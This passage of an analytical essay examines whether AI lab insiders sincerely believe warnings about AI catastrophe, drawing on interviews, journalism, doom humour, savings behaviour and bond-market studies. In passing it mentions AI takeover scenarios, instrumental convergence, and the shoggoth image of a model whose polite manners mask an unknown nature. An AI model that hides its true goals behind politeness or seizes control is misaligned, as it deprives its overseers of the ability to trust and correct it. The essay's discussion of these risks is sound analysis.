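The most common objection was that researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI. Others replied that humans have badly aligned goals too, that companies would test systems and catch the faults before release, that designers would choose better goals, or that AI doesn't need to be perfectly aligned to be safe. Gates also asked about instrumental convergence, and interviewees were again divided. Many of those who disagreed thought that nobody would design goals that led to it, or that people or other AI systems would monitor the AI.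 Seventeen interviewees said they worried more about people misusing AI, and 11 thought that other dangers to humanity were greater.

These substantive answers suggest sincerity, since people who considered the subject a joke would have had little reason to spend part of an hour explaining how testing might fail or succeed. But the interviews can't show how much the issue mattered to anyone before the email arrived. Thirty of those who accepted the main argument had never heard of AI alignment, so they were giving a first reaction to a sympathetic interviewer who was paying them.

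When Gates followed up with participants five to six months later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said the interview had caused them to do something new at work. This fits Schwitzgebel's view that people's judgments change first and their habits change slowly or never. Some participants may also have had no reason to work differently, for example if they work on medical imaging and their estimate of AI risk rose only from 1% to 3%.

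Gates asked some interviewees whether they would consider working on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of those said they would first need to learn more, or need a more specific research question or an incentive. Those who weren't interested said that they had other priorities and skills, or that it wasn't their problem to address. The proportion who were interested probably overstates interest across the field, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments.

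The transcript coding was also rough. One person who knew what the study was about did most of it, and no colleague checked all of it. More important, the interviewees were mostly not the people who now warn about AI. Sixty-six of the 97 worked only in academia, and 38 were doctoral students. Gates's study is therefore good evidence that ordinary researchers could take the argument seriously when somebody explained it to them, but it provides little evidence about people at the labs.

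### Lab insiders on camera

In late September 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published filmed interviews on frominside.ai with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The participants described their concern as sincere and denied that it was marketing, according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

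Their estimates differed widely. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more, and called that "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's odds to a coin toss. *Superintelligenza artificiale*, Punto Informatico's Italian account of the videos, remarks on how calmly he said it, as if he were discussing the weather forecast.

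People who have held a belief for years stop getting upset each time they state it, as doctors do when they talk about survival rates, so Irving's calm doesn't show that he is insincere, though viewers may take it that way. It would count against his sincerity only if he were calm everywhere, including when making decisions that an even chance of everyone dying ought to affect, and a video can't show that.

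Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers that they should absolutely distrust what she said because the lab pays her. Honesty about her position is a simpler explanation for this remark than marketing, though a clever marketer might say the same thing. Her pay could bias her in either direction, since the company gains if people think its product is powerful and loses if they decide to ban it.

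SMARTmania reports that Nanda, when asked why he stays, said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Jeffrey Ladish, the only former Anthropic employee in the released videos, left because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. The two have similar fears but drew opposite conclusions about where to work, so staying at a lab doesn't by itself show what someone believes.

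Palisade released 12 of the 22 interviews it had filmed. It says the sample isn't representative, because it recruited through its contacts, the people who agreed were mainly those with something to say, and safety staff are overrepresented. It also says that it broadly agrees with Coxon. The videos are not a sound basis for estimating how many lab employees are afraid, because twelve people chosen for being worried would look the same whether 5% or 80% of their colleagues agreed with them.

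The videos are better evidence against the claim that nobody inside the labs really believes the warnings, because a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute it. Several participants gave their names and showed their faces while still working at the companies they criticised. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, said the leading labs are "racing each other, kind of blindfolded". The participants also said labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution, so they had something to lose by speaking.

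### Sun's reporting from San Francisco

Jasmine Sun, a San Francisco journalist who calls her work an "anthropology of disruption", has spent more time among AI people in ordinary settings than anyone discussed so far. She goes to the parties and conferences, and has had hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers from the leading labs, both friends and strangers. She spoke to more than 50 technical researchers, economists and policy specialists for a New York Times essay published in April 2026, as she recounts in jasmi.news' *notes on AI, labor, and China*.

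She asked the lab researchers what advice they would give to an average American 17-year-old who gets Bs at school and doesn't think much about AI. Whatever their politics, almost all of them said they had no idea. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in June 2026, she described a "quiet consensus" in the industry that AI will displace large numbers of workers within a few years.

This question is good for detecting half-belief because it is about a particular teenager rather than the future in general. People who had merely learned to talk about disruption could have given stock advice about studying hard and learning to code. The question tested their belief in job losses. Sun told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that lab researchers also commonly believe there is something like a 10% chance of AI killing everybody, but she didn't report a similar test of that belief.

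She asked them why they build it anyway. The most common answer was that the benefits would be worth the risks: an end to disease, very cheap goods, and a life of leisure on a universal basic income. Many also thought that somebody would build superintelligence whatever they did, so they might as well be there to make it safer. Some wanted a financial stake in the future before their labour lost its value. Each of these reasons is compatible with a real fear of catastrophe, but people who do the work for the high salary might give them too. An interviewer can't easily tell whether the reasons led to the decision or were found later to justify it.

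Sun met a few influential people who were indifferent to whether humans stay in control, or would even prefer that they didn't. One told her at a conference that while everybody else was worried about what would happen to humans, he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning people, would still be in charge. She thinks such views are rare in the labs.

Her account has the usual weaknesses of reporting from inside a small community. Her sources are anonymous, nobody else can check the conversations, and she chose whom to talk to. "Almost everyone" is her impression, not a count. But she has no obvious reason to make the fear look deeper than it is, and she openly criticizes the people she describes.

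Sun also noticed opposing pressures on what people say. Among start-up founders and investors, "doomer" has become an insult for someone who would have stopped the Industrial Revolution, and young people learn to avoid the label. It carries less stigma in the labs, where many people share the concern and Hinton's reputation has made safety research respectable. People there may gain by sounding worried. Sun suggests that an executive might pretend to care a great deal about safety to attract the best researchers, who do care about it. A worried remark inside a lab is therefore weaker evidence of private belief than the same remark at an investors' dinner.

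### Jokes about doom since 1970

People in computing joked about the dangers of AI long before there was much to fear. The best-known line, attributed to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, is that if we are lucky, the machines might decide to keep us as pets. It comes from Brad Darrach's November 1970 article in *Life* magazine about a robot called Shakey. Minsky later denied making another remark that Darrach attributed to him, a forecast that a machine would match an average human within three to eight years. Because Minsky disputed Darrach's accuracy, the pets line is weak evidence of what Minsky thought.

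Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, told *Omni* magazine in 1987 that he could picture a time when humans would be to robots what dogs are to humans, and that he was rooting for the machines. His remark is hard to distinguish from what Sun heard about the monkeys. Sun concluded from a whole conversation that the man she spoke with more or less meant it. Shannon's seriousness is harder to judge because readers have only a sentence or two from him, and he was famous for juggling and building playful gadgets.

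In December 2022, a Twitter user called Tetraspace posted a drawing of a shoggoth, a shapeless monster with many eyes from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. The monster represented a language model, and a small smiley-face mask on a second version represented the training that makes a model polite. The drawing spread quickly among AI researchers. When Kevin Roose wrote about it in the New York Times in May 2023, Tetraspace explained that the monster wasn't necessarily evil, but that its true nature might be unknowable. Many researchers seriously accept the technical claim behind the joke, that a chatbot's good manners reveal little about the underlying model.

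People have also turned p(doom) into small talk. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, has a segment called "What's Your P(Doom)?", styled with a mock trademark sign. In the episode *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity*, with two former Hollywood producers, he compares himself to Icarus: "Do I think my wings are gonna be burned off? Also, yes." One guest says that if everyone is going to die, she wants a dramatic ending, and the other says that they are scared. The episode also covers whether to have children when p(doom) is high, and its page includes a request for donations to a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development.

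Sun examined another joke, about the "permanent underclass" that everyone without shares in an AI company will supposedly join. Qureshi asked her whether this was only posturing and edgy humour by men in tech. Sun agreed that it was an edgy joke and said most people don't literally believe in a permanent underclass, even if they expect mass unemployment and more inequality. But she had met many young workers who took jobs at AI labs because they were afraid of ending up in it. A friend of hers, a doctoral student at Berkeley, said about half her cohort were leaving early for the labs.

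Both sides of the argument tend to miss that a joke can exaggerate something the speaker does believe. Somebody who says "we're all going to die" may not expect that to happen but still think the risk is a few percent. The students' career moves are only weak evidence that fear lies behind the joke, though, because high salaries would attract them to the labs anyway.

### What nuclear weapons professionals were doing

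Researchers have studied humour and jargon more closely among nuclear strategists, who also worked on something that could destroy civilisation. Carol Cohn, a feminist scholar, attended a summer workshop with American strategists in 1984, then spent a year among them at a university centre and published the results as *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987).

Cohn had expected the people she met to be callous, but she found them likeable. Their language disturbed her, with terms such as "clean bombs" and "collateral damage". The crew of a Trident submarine called the section that held the missiles the "Christmas tree farm". As she learned the vocabulary, she found it fun to use and felt less afraid, because its speakers take the position of planners rather than victims. She also found that she could not say certain things in it. The nearest term to "peace" was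 "strategic stability", and anyone who insisted on saying "peace" sounded like an activist instead of an expert.

These people knew the casualty estimates better than almost anyone, and none of them thought nuclear weapons were harmless. They used jokes and jargon while fully aware of the danger, and this helped them work with it every day. This matters for AI because outsiders often take flippancy as proof that the speaker can't be serious.

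The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson came to a different conclusion about a neighbouring group, the scientists who designed warheads at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Gusterson, a former anti-nuclear activist, did fieldwork among them for *Nuclear Rites* (1996). He found people with varied politics who had thought about the ethics of their work and sincerely believed that the weapons would deter war. Many activists had thought that the scientists must be in denial. In his account, the scientists' confidence came from training, secrecy and above all nuclear tests, because they felt in control when a device they had helped to design behaved as predicted.

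Cohn's and Gusterson's accounts can both be right, since strategists work mainly with words and weapons designers work mainly with devices. But Gusterson's account is a reason not to assume that every calm expert is repressing fear. The Livermore scientists were calm because they believed their work made the world safer. Nanda gives a similar reason for staying at DeepMind. An outsider can reject such a belief and still accept that the person holds it.

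The comparison is limited because everybody agreed on what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether the catastrophe is possible at all. A joke about AI can therefore express doubt about the danger itself, which a joke about nuclear war could hardly do. Cohn's findings show what flippancy can conceal, but not what it usually conceals in San Francisco.

### Three ways to read the jokes

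People may joke about doom because they don't believe in it, because they do believe in it and joking helps them cope, or because joking lets them raise the subject without looking foolish.

If the jokes express disbelief, people who make them should give very low estimates when asked in earnest, and should lose interest when the conversation turns serious. Sun's remark that most people don't literally believe in the permanent underclass offers some support for this reading. So does the easy use of p(doom) as a conversation opener, since people don't usually make small talk about dangers they believe they face. Shapira is a clear exception, because he jokes about his wings burning and also campaigns in earnest. One podcast host can't represent an industry, but his case shows that someone can joke about a risk and still believe in it.

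If the jokes make a sincere belief bearable, they should be most common among the most worried people and should continue among friends, where nobody needs to be careful. Cohn's experience supports this, because she felt the fear recede as she learned to talk like the strategists. The shoggoth also fits, because it was popular among people who already shared the concern and had no need to disguise it from each other. But it also worked as a badge, as Van Leeuwen's account of credence would predict, and people display badges for many reasons besides fear.

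If the jokes are cover for real fear, people should joke most where an earnest warning would hurt them, and stop once such warnings become respectable. Sun supports this reading by calling the memes a "release valve" for things people feel they can't say. She observes that "doomer" is a worse insult among investors than in the labs, so investors should be joking more if the reading is right. In September 2026, after Coxon's thread, several insiders, including Hubinger, spoke in public without any humour, which fits this reading. But the Hugging Face break-in is a rival explanation, since it may have frightened people who had joked only because they weren't frightened yet.

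Nobody seems to have counted jokes in either place, or before and after September, or asked people who joke about doom to estimate its probability in private. Either study would be cheap. The existing evidence is good enough to reject the view that joking proves disbelief, but it doesn't show what share of the jokes come from people who are afraid.

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes Coxon's claim that insiders admit in private to fears they play down in the press. This is the only direct report of how the same people behave in both settings. If the fear were a marketing campaign, they would express it to the press and be calm in the office. Coxon's claim rests on his memory of conversations that nobody else can check. But if he is right about the people he worked with, anyone who judges their sincerity by their public statements will underestimate how worried they are.

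## Conduct and market prices: whether people act on the belief

The way these engineers live is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks. Doubters often argue that if the engineers believed AI might kill everyone, they would refuse to build it, stop saving for old age and bet money on disaster. That argument relies on three questionable assumptions: that quitting would reduce the danger, that a chance of extinction makes saving pointless, and that someone could collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

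### Building what one fears

Many of the lab researchers Sun spoke to said that somebody would build superintelligence whatever they did, and Nanda says he stays at Google DeepMind because his work reduces the risks. Elon Musk, who had called AI "far more dangerous than nukes" before he started his own AI company, said in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet until he realised it was happening with or without him, and "you can either be a spectator or a participant". He thought the outcome would most likely be good, but even if it weren't, he said, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." That last reason is closer to the pull of discovery and has nothing to do with making AI safer, and a person can feel that pull while fully believing in the danger.

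*Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Musk and accepts that such reasoning is part of the explanation, but gives more weight to habit, optimism and a lack of real conviction. Structural engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will fail seriously in fifty years, whereas Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at 10% to 25% and continued developing it. The essay also cites Sam Altman's remark, made before he co-founded OpenAI, that AI would most likely end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. It describes the remark as lacking grief or horror and suggests that people who talk like this don't quite believe what they are saying.

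Yudkowsky and Soares know many of the lab leaders, so their guess is some evidence, but they are inferring belief from tone, and Cohn's strategists show how unreliable that is. The bridge comparison also overlooks that an engineer who refuses to approve an unsafe bridge can usually stop it from opening, whereas a company simply replaces an AI engineer who resigns.

Suppose an engineer thinks the chance of catastrophe will be 10% if she leaves her lab. If she stays, she expects her safety work to lower it by 0.01 percentage points. She also expects to make the models a little more useful, which speeds up the AI race and adds 0.002 points. By her estimates, the risk is 9.992% if she stays, so staying is the right choice even if she cares only about the risk. Now suppose she has underestimated her effect on the race, and her work on the models actually adds 0.02 points. The risk is then 10.01%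 if she stays, so she should leave.

She would make the same decision if she put the risk at 1% or 60% instead of 10%, because all that matters is whether her presence raises or lowers it. An observer who sees her stay therefore learns almost nothing about how dangerous she thinks AI is. Her decision depends on her estimate of her own influence, which includes a guess about who would replace her. Nobody can measure hundredths of a percentage point of extinction risk, and someone with a very large salary has a strong motive to guess in favor of staying. There is therefore more reason to doubt her estimate of her influence than to doubt that she is afraid.

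A thousand engineers could also each reason this way correctly and still produce a worse result than if they had all stopped together. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the position of an OpenAI researcher who sees the danger but stands to make a fortune by staying. As far as he can tell, quitting would change nothing, because he expects OpenAI to go on without him and Google to go on without OpenAI.

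Some people do leave, and Coxon gave up shares that were two months from vesting. Giving up money like this is better evidence of sincerity than anything a person can say while staying, because someone who is merely promoting a product has little reason to do it. But it doesn't show how likely the person thinks disaster is, since someone might give up a fortune over a 2% chance of killing everyone. Leaving can also bring rewards, such as public attention, that partly make up for the loss.

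A few people's conduct is consistent with their belief because they don't think human extinction would be so terrible. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for success), has asked an audience to consider whether it would be so bad if AI killed us all and humans were not the final form of intelligent life.

### What a risk of extinction does to savings

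Someone who was certain that humanity would die out next year would have no reason to save. Most of the engineers' estimates are far lower, so their savings should change far less. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give a simple way to work out by how much. A person who thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction next year and borrows $10 at no interest expects to repay only $5 on average, because half the time nobody will be around to repay or collect the loan. She should be willing to borrow at any rate up to 100%, at which she would owe $20 and expect to repay $10 on average, the amount she borrowed.

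The same calculation works for other estimates. The table treats the risk as spread evenly over the period and leaves out everything else that affects a person's finances.

| Chance of extinction | Risk per year | Borrowing pays below an interest rate of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% within ten years | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 50% within ten years | 6.7% | 7.2% |
| 50% within five years | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| 50% within one year | 50% | 100% |

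Hubinger's estimate is just above the top row. A colleague who shared it should discount future money by about one percentage point a year more than someone with no such fear. The difference wouldn't be noticeable in her bank account, because a new baby or a good bonus would affect it more. If the danger continued at the same rate for thirty years, she would still have a 73% chance of living in a world where she needed her pension. Paying into a pension is therefore consistent with a 10% estimate, but harder to reconcile with even odds of extinction within five years.

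People save less when they expect to die early, so it makes some sense to look at savings. Chow and colleagues cite research on Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years. People who learn early that they carry the gene are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. When a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives in Malawi, people responded by saving more and spending more on education. A few studies also found that Americans who thought nuclear war more likely during the Cold War saved less, although Chow and colleagues think this research has severe limitations.

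Expecting powerful AI can also be a reason to save more, as it was for the researchers who told Sun they wanted a financial stake in the future. A lab employee who saves most of his salary may therefore be as convinced that powerful AI is coming as one who spends it all, and their savings would not show whether either of them expected extinction or just unemployment.

### Bets that nobody can collect

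A person who bets that humanity will be extinct by 2036 cannot collect if she is right. To profit from the belief, she has to bet that other people will become frightened, or excited, while there is still time to collect. Chow and colleagues suggest betting against long-term government bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. They note that Paul Christiano had publicly said he held such a position in 30-year bonds, so at least one prominent pessimist has invested according to his view of AI.

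This bet fails if investors never get the chance to change their minds, for example because an AI takes over in a night. It can also pay off without any catastrophe, since Chow and colleagues expect rates to rise if AI makes everyone rich. Their reasoning starts from a standard formula in economics, the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), and *g* is the economy's growth rate. *ρ* measures how much people discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it, and *σ* measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption over time. People who expect to die soon or become rich have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% a year raises the real interest rate from 3% to 31%.

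*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version of their argument, defines the two extremes as growth above 30% a year and human extinction. In the original post, Chow and colleagues assumed a yearly chance of transformative AI that starts at 2% and rises to 4%, and a 15% chance that such AI, once it arrives, kills everyone. Their model gave a real interest rate of 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI, and a 30-year real rate of 5.9% with these probabilities. With even odds of transformative AI within about five years, the 30-year rate would have been 13 percentage points higher than with no prospect of it. The actual US 30-year real rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%.

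They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly underestimating it. In March 2026, Halperin found that little had changed. On the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he said that the 30-year real rate had reached 2.75%, the highest in more than twenty years, but was still within the historical range. He thought the rise since the pandemic probably came from monetary policy and the fight against inflation. He contrasted the bond market with people in San Francisco, who are staking tens of billions of dollars and their careers on the belief that a new industrial revolution is coming soon.

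Those people are acting on a belief that AI will be enormously powerful, which is only part of the pessimists' view. Interest rates can't isolate the belief that AI could be fatal either. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance that transformative AI would be fatal from 0% to 100%, the predicted rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The predicted rate depends almost entirely on when investors expect transformative AI to arrive.

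A modest fear of extinction would also be hard to detect in bond prices. If every investor saw a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and expected nothing else from AI, ten-year rates would be about one percentage point higher. Thirty-year rates would rise by only about a third of a point if the danger then passed. In 2022, the 30-year real rate rose by two points, most plausibly because of inflation, war and central bank policy. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't expect explosive economic growth within a few years, but weak evidence that they would reject an estimate like Hubinger's. They are no evidence about the engineers' sincerity, since pension funds and banks may disagree with the engineers.

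Some economists also dispute the theory. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution (2025), objects that "economic growth" is not one thing. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the model, the gains go to people who own risky assets, while those who buy safe bonds expect to be worse off and keep saving. If Maresca is right, rates could be low even when people firmly believe an AI boom is coming. But his objection is about growth and doesn't address the argument that people who expect to die have less reason to save.

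### Bond yields around model releases

The level of interest rates depends on many things, so Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied changes in rates instead. If investors take transformative AI seriously, they should revalue long-term bonds when they learn something new about it. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. It tracks the yields on US government bonds (the annual return from holding a bond to maturity) for 30 trading days before and after each release.

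Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and the drop lasted about six weeks after the release. Inflation-protected bonds showed the same pattern. To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. With a window of 15 trading days on each side, and after a correction for testing many bonds at once, chance would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time. With the full 30 days, the figure is about 13%, so the evidence for the longer window is much weaker.

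They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The forecasters' expected date for general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the other 13. The fall in yields came mainly from the 17 that looked like faster progress. For these, the corrected probability of a chance result was under 1% with the short window and 4% with the long one. The result kept the same direction when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one, two or three releases, though dropping some combinations made it statistically insignificant.

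The fall in yields is surprising because, by the Ramsey rule, news of faster AI progress should raise them, whether investors expect a boom or a catastrophe. Taken literally, the fall means that each release made investors expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that it would take a drop of about 0.1 percentage points per release in the yearly chance of such an outcome. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly estimate of at least 2.9% and lower it as the models improved. That is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the numbers surprisingly large.

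They also test whether extreme outcomes explain the whole fall by comparing ordinary and inflation-protected bonds that mature on the same day. Both would be worthless after human extinction. If investors had changed their minds only about extinction or unlimited abundance, the prices of the two bonds would have moved in proportion. At long maturities they didn't, which suggests that investors also changed their minds about ordinary economic matters such as inflation.

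Other economists have proposed explanations, such as Maresca's, that don't require pessimism about growth. Another is that AI enriches wealthy people, who save much of what they gain and put some of it into safe bonds. Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that investors are lowering their growth expectations. In their explanation, as Andrews and Farboodi describe it, faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. But the price of insurance against a US default barely moved around the releases, which counts against that idea.

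Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) compares closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. As Andrews and Farboodi report, he found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones. If investors were reacting only to how fast AI was improving, the effect would be unlikely to change direction with the licence. His result fits better with the idea that investors care about who will profit.

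Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take seriously the possibility that AI will transform the economy. Their evidence supports this, at least for the weeks closest to a release, but it doesn't show that investors fear a catastrophe. Readers who cite the study as proof that bond investors believe the pessimists are misreading it, since in the simplest model greater fear of extinction moves yields up, the opposite of what the study found.

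### The November 2026 fall in AI shares

Share prices are an even worse guide to fear of extinction. They could fall if investors feared that AI would kill everyone, but they also fall when companies look likely to earn less. The largest recent drop came on November 5, 2026, two days after the Democrats won the US midterm elections. The Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% and the chipmaker Nvidia fell 9.3%, according to NDTV. Nam reports in *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* that shares lost more than $2 trillion in market value, a day after rising on relief that the election had a clear result.

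Investors and analysts who spoke to reporters attributed the fall, which came two months after Coxon's thread, to the prospect of a Democratic Congress rather than to the warnings. They expected such a Congress to regulate AI more strictly and make it harder to build data centres. CNA's *AI, data-center stocks slump as Democratic sweep clouds expansion plans* cites the bank UBS's estimate that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity due to be added in the United States in 2028. Investors were also already worried that the companies were spending too much.

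Anyone who sold shares because Congress might slow AI down feared the remedy the pessimists want. An investor who mainly feared a catastrophe should have found the election reassuring. The fall in share prices therefore doesn't measure belief in catastrophe, and a recovery wouldn't show that the belief had faded.

### Conduct that would tell us more

The fall does help with a different test of sincerity, because it gives a rough idea of what a slowdown could cost people who own shares in AI companies. If an engineer says he stays because a rival would build the technology anyway, and he means it, he should welcome an agreement that would stop rivals too. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* complains that lab researchers who gave China as their reason didn't even raise the idea of a treaty. The lab employees who signed the open letter of July 2026 did ask for a coordinated slowdown, which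 could make those who own shares poorer.

The test isn't perfect. The head of a leading company might want a slowdown because it would hold back competitors, and a sincere pessimist might oppose one because he thinks, like Senator Cruz, that China would ignore it. But to pass the test, people have to give up something they could keep by staying quiet, whereas anyone who demands that they resign or empty their pension accounts is assuming an answer to the questions discussed above.

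Someone's conduct can show that he doesn't believe what he says, for example if he claims that the end is nearly certain and close but starts a long training programme for a career he says will never exist. But we can't tell from conduct whether an engineer believes the risk is 1% or 10%, because in either case he could reasonably stay in his job, pay into his pension, decline to bet against government bonds and sign the letter.

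## The arguments for dismissing the warnings, and the replies

Critics can accept that the engineers are sincere and still dismiss their warnings. They argue that people profit from the fear, that it resembles a religion, that those who voice it are experts in something else, that earlier predictions of apocalypse were wrong, and that no evidence could disprove the claim.

Each of these points justifies discounting a warning to the extent that it shows the speaker would have given the same warning even if there were no danger. A point that shows only that the speaker is greedy or strange has no bearing on the danger, and a listener who relies on it is dismissing the warning rather than discounting it. Even a completely discounted warning leaves the listener's estimate of the risk unchanged, so proving that every warning from a lab is advertising would not show that AI is safe.

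### Who gains from the fear

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, lists possible motives for the warnings in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, his Halloween letter in The Batch. Companies that train large models have pushed governments to impose heavy rules on their competitors, including those that give their models away. Entrepreneurs use the danger to attract investors, by suggesting that a technology that can destroy the world must be worth a lot. Warnings are also an easy way to get attention, and they allow a company or a legislator to play the saviour. New safety laws also create customers for anyone who sells help with compliance.

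Ng says he has also seen a less calculated process, in which people make a mild statement about the dangers, receive praise for it and become more alarmist over time, until they keep going because they want to stay consistent. This can happen without anyone lying, so evidence of sincerity, such as Coxon's lost shares, doesn't rebut Ng's explanation.

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses "criti-hype" for a related problem, in which critics accept sellers' claims about how powerful a technology is but turn the promises into threats, and so advertise the product for free. The Vice podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the idea to AI. In a 2024 essay summarised in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel complains that scholars who say they care about harm would rather study the latest hyped technology, which few people use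 yet, than things that hurt people now.

Fear can help sell products. In Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, Russell Johnson of the University of Chicago describes a Super Bowl commercial in which the Alexa+ assistant kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in various ways. He also quotes Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, whose slogan is "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster." Their book *The AI Con* accuses some signatories of public warnings of hyping AI to attract money, but accepts that others are worried.

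But AI companies also have a strong interest in playing the danger down. The fall in AI shares in November 2026 showed how much investors fear stricter regulation, and a chief executive who tells the public that his product may kill them makes such regulation more likely. A company might still want to cause enough fear to impress investors but not enough to make Congress act. Hubinger's post would serve that purpose poorly, because he admitted in it that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

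Commercial interest also does little to explain the warnings of academics such as Stuart Russell, or of Coxon, who had left. Academics can gain attention and research money by warning about AI, but they can also gain attention by reassuring people, as LeCun does. Ng tells readers he is strongly in favour of open source, which safety laws might restrict. He deserves credit for saying so, but anyone who discounts a lab's warning because of its interests should discount his reassurance for the same reason.

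Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, draws a harsher conclusion from the history of the labs, arguing that governments should not listen to people who warn about AI but helped the labs get started. Torres compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then demands to be made captain. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* recounts how Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who calls AI by far the biggest risk of the century, invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first big funding round, of $124 million. DeepMind's founders met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky had helped to start.

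Their earlier plans for making AI safe seem to have sped up the race, which is a good reason to distrust their advice on what to do and not to put them in charge. But people should still take their warnings seriously enough to investigate the danger.

Other critics mainly object that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Techdirt quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan on a 2023 open letter. He considered the long-term concerns valid but said that people had "repeatedly strategically deployed" them as a diversion. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) borrows the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries" for problems that it would be nice to have instead of the present ones. *Attention on existential risk from AI* notes others' reply that the two concerns can coexist. If Narayanan is right, that may be a reason to talk less about extinction,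 but not to consider it less likely.

Self-interest therefore justifies giving less weight to particular claims, above all a company's claims about how powerful its products are and which laws would make them safe. Ng goes no further than this, writing that any one person's motives are hard to guess and that arguments about substance should carry the most weight.

### Religion and science fiction

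In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued that the popular books of roboticists and futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. They describe a deeply flawed present, a coming transformation, and a new and purified body, in this case digital, for those who enter the new world.

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, treated the resemblance as a reason for disbelief in a talk in Zagreb, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). The talk was still reaching new readers through pages such as Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026). Cegłowski distinguishes two ways of judging a strange claim. A listener taking the inside view weighs the arguments, while one taking the outside view looks at who is making them and how. In his example, if people in robes come to the door and make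 an irrefutable case that a UFO will land in two years, the listener should still conclude that they belong to a cult.

He thinks AI risk looks just as bad from outside. Believers expect an all-knowing, all-powerful being that will be either benevolent or a devil. They say everyone must act now, and they need money. He calls this "Religion 2.0" and says it gives committed atheists the comforts of faith.

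Cegłowski also says he is too easily persuaded to rely only on his own judgment of the arguments. As a young man he used to drive home through the Vermont woods listening to a radio show about fringe theories, and sometimes he stopped under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. Someone who would believe a clever argument whether or not it was true learns nothing from being convinced by it, so it is reasonable for him to look at other kinds of evidence.

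MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) accepts that appearances count for something before the listener has heard the arguments, but holds that they count for little afterwards. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, and anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. Religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and only the arguments and results can show which does. A useful objection should work better against false claims than true ones, and MIRI complains that "this sounds crazy" works about as well against both.

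MIRI overstates this a little. Most movements that expected the end of the world were wrong, so resembling one is some evidence of being wrong. MIRI also assumes that listeners can tell good arguments from bad ones, and Cegłowski doubts that he can. But a listener who judges by appearances has to reconsider when the appearances change. In 2016 Cegłowski could compare the believers to people in robes. The people who take the risk seriously now include a Nobel laureate, the heads of several AI companies and many of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys.

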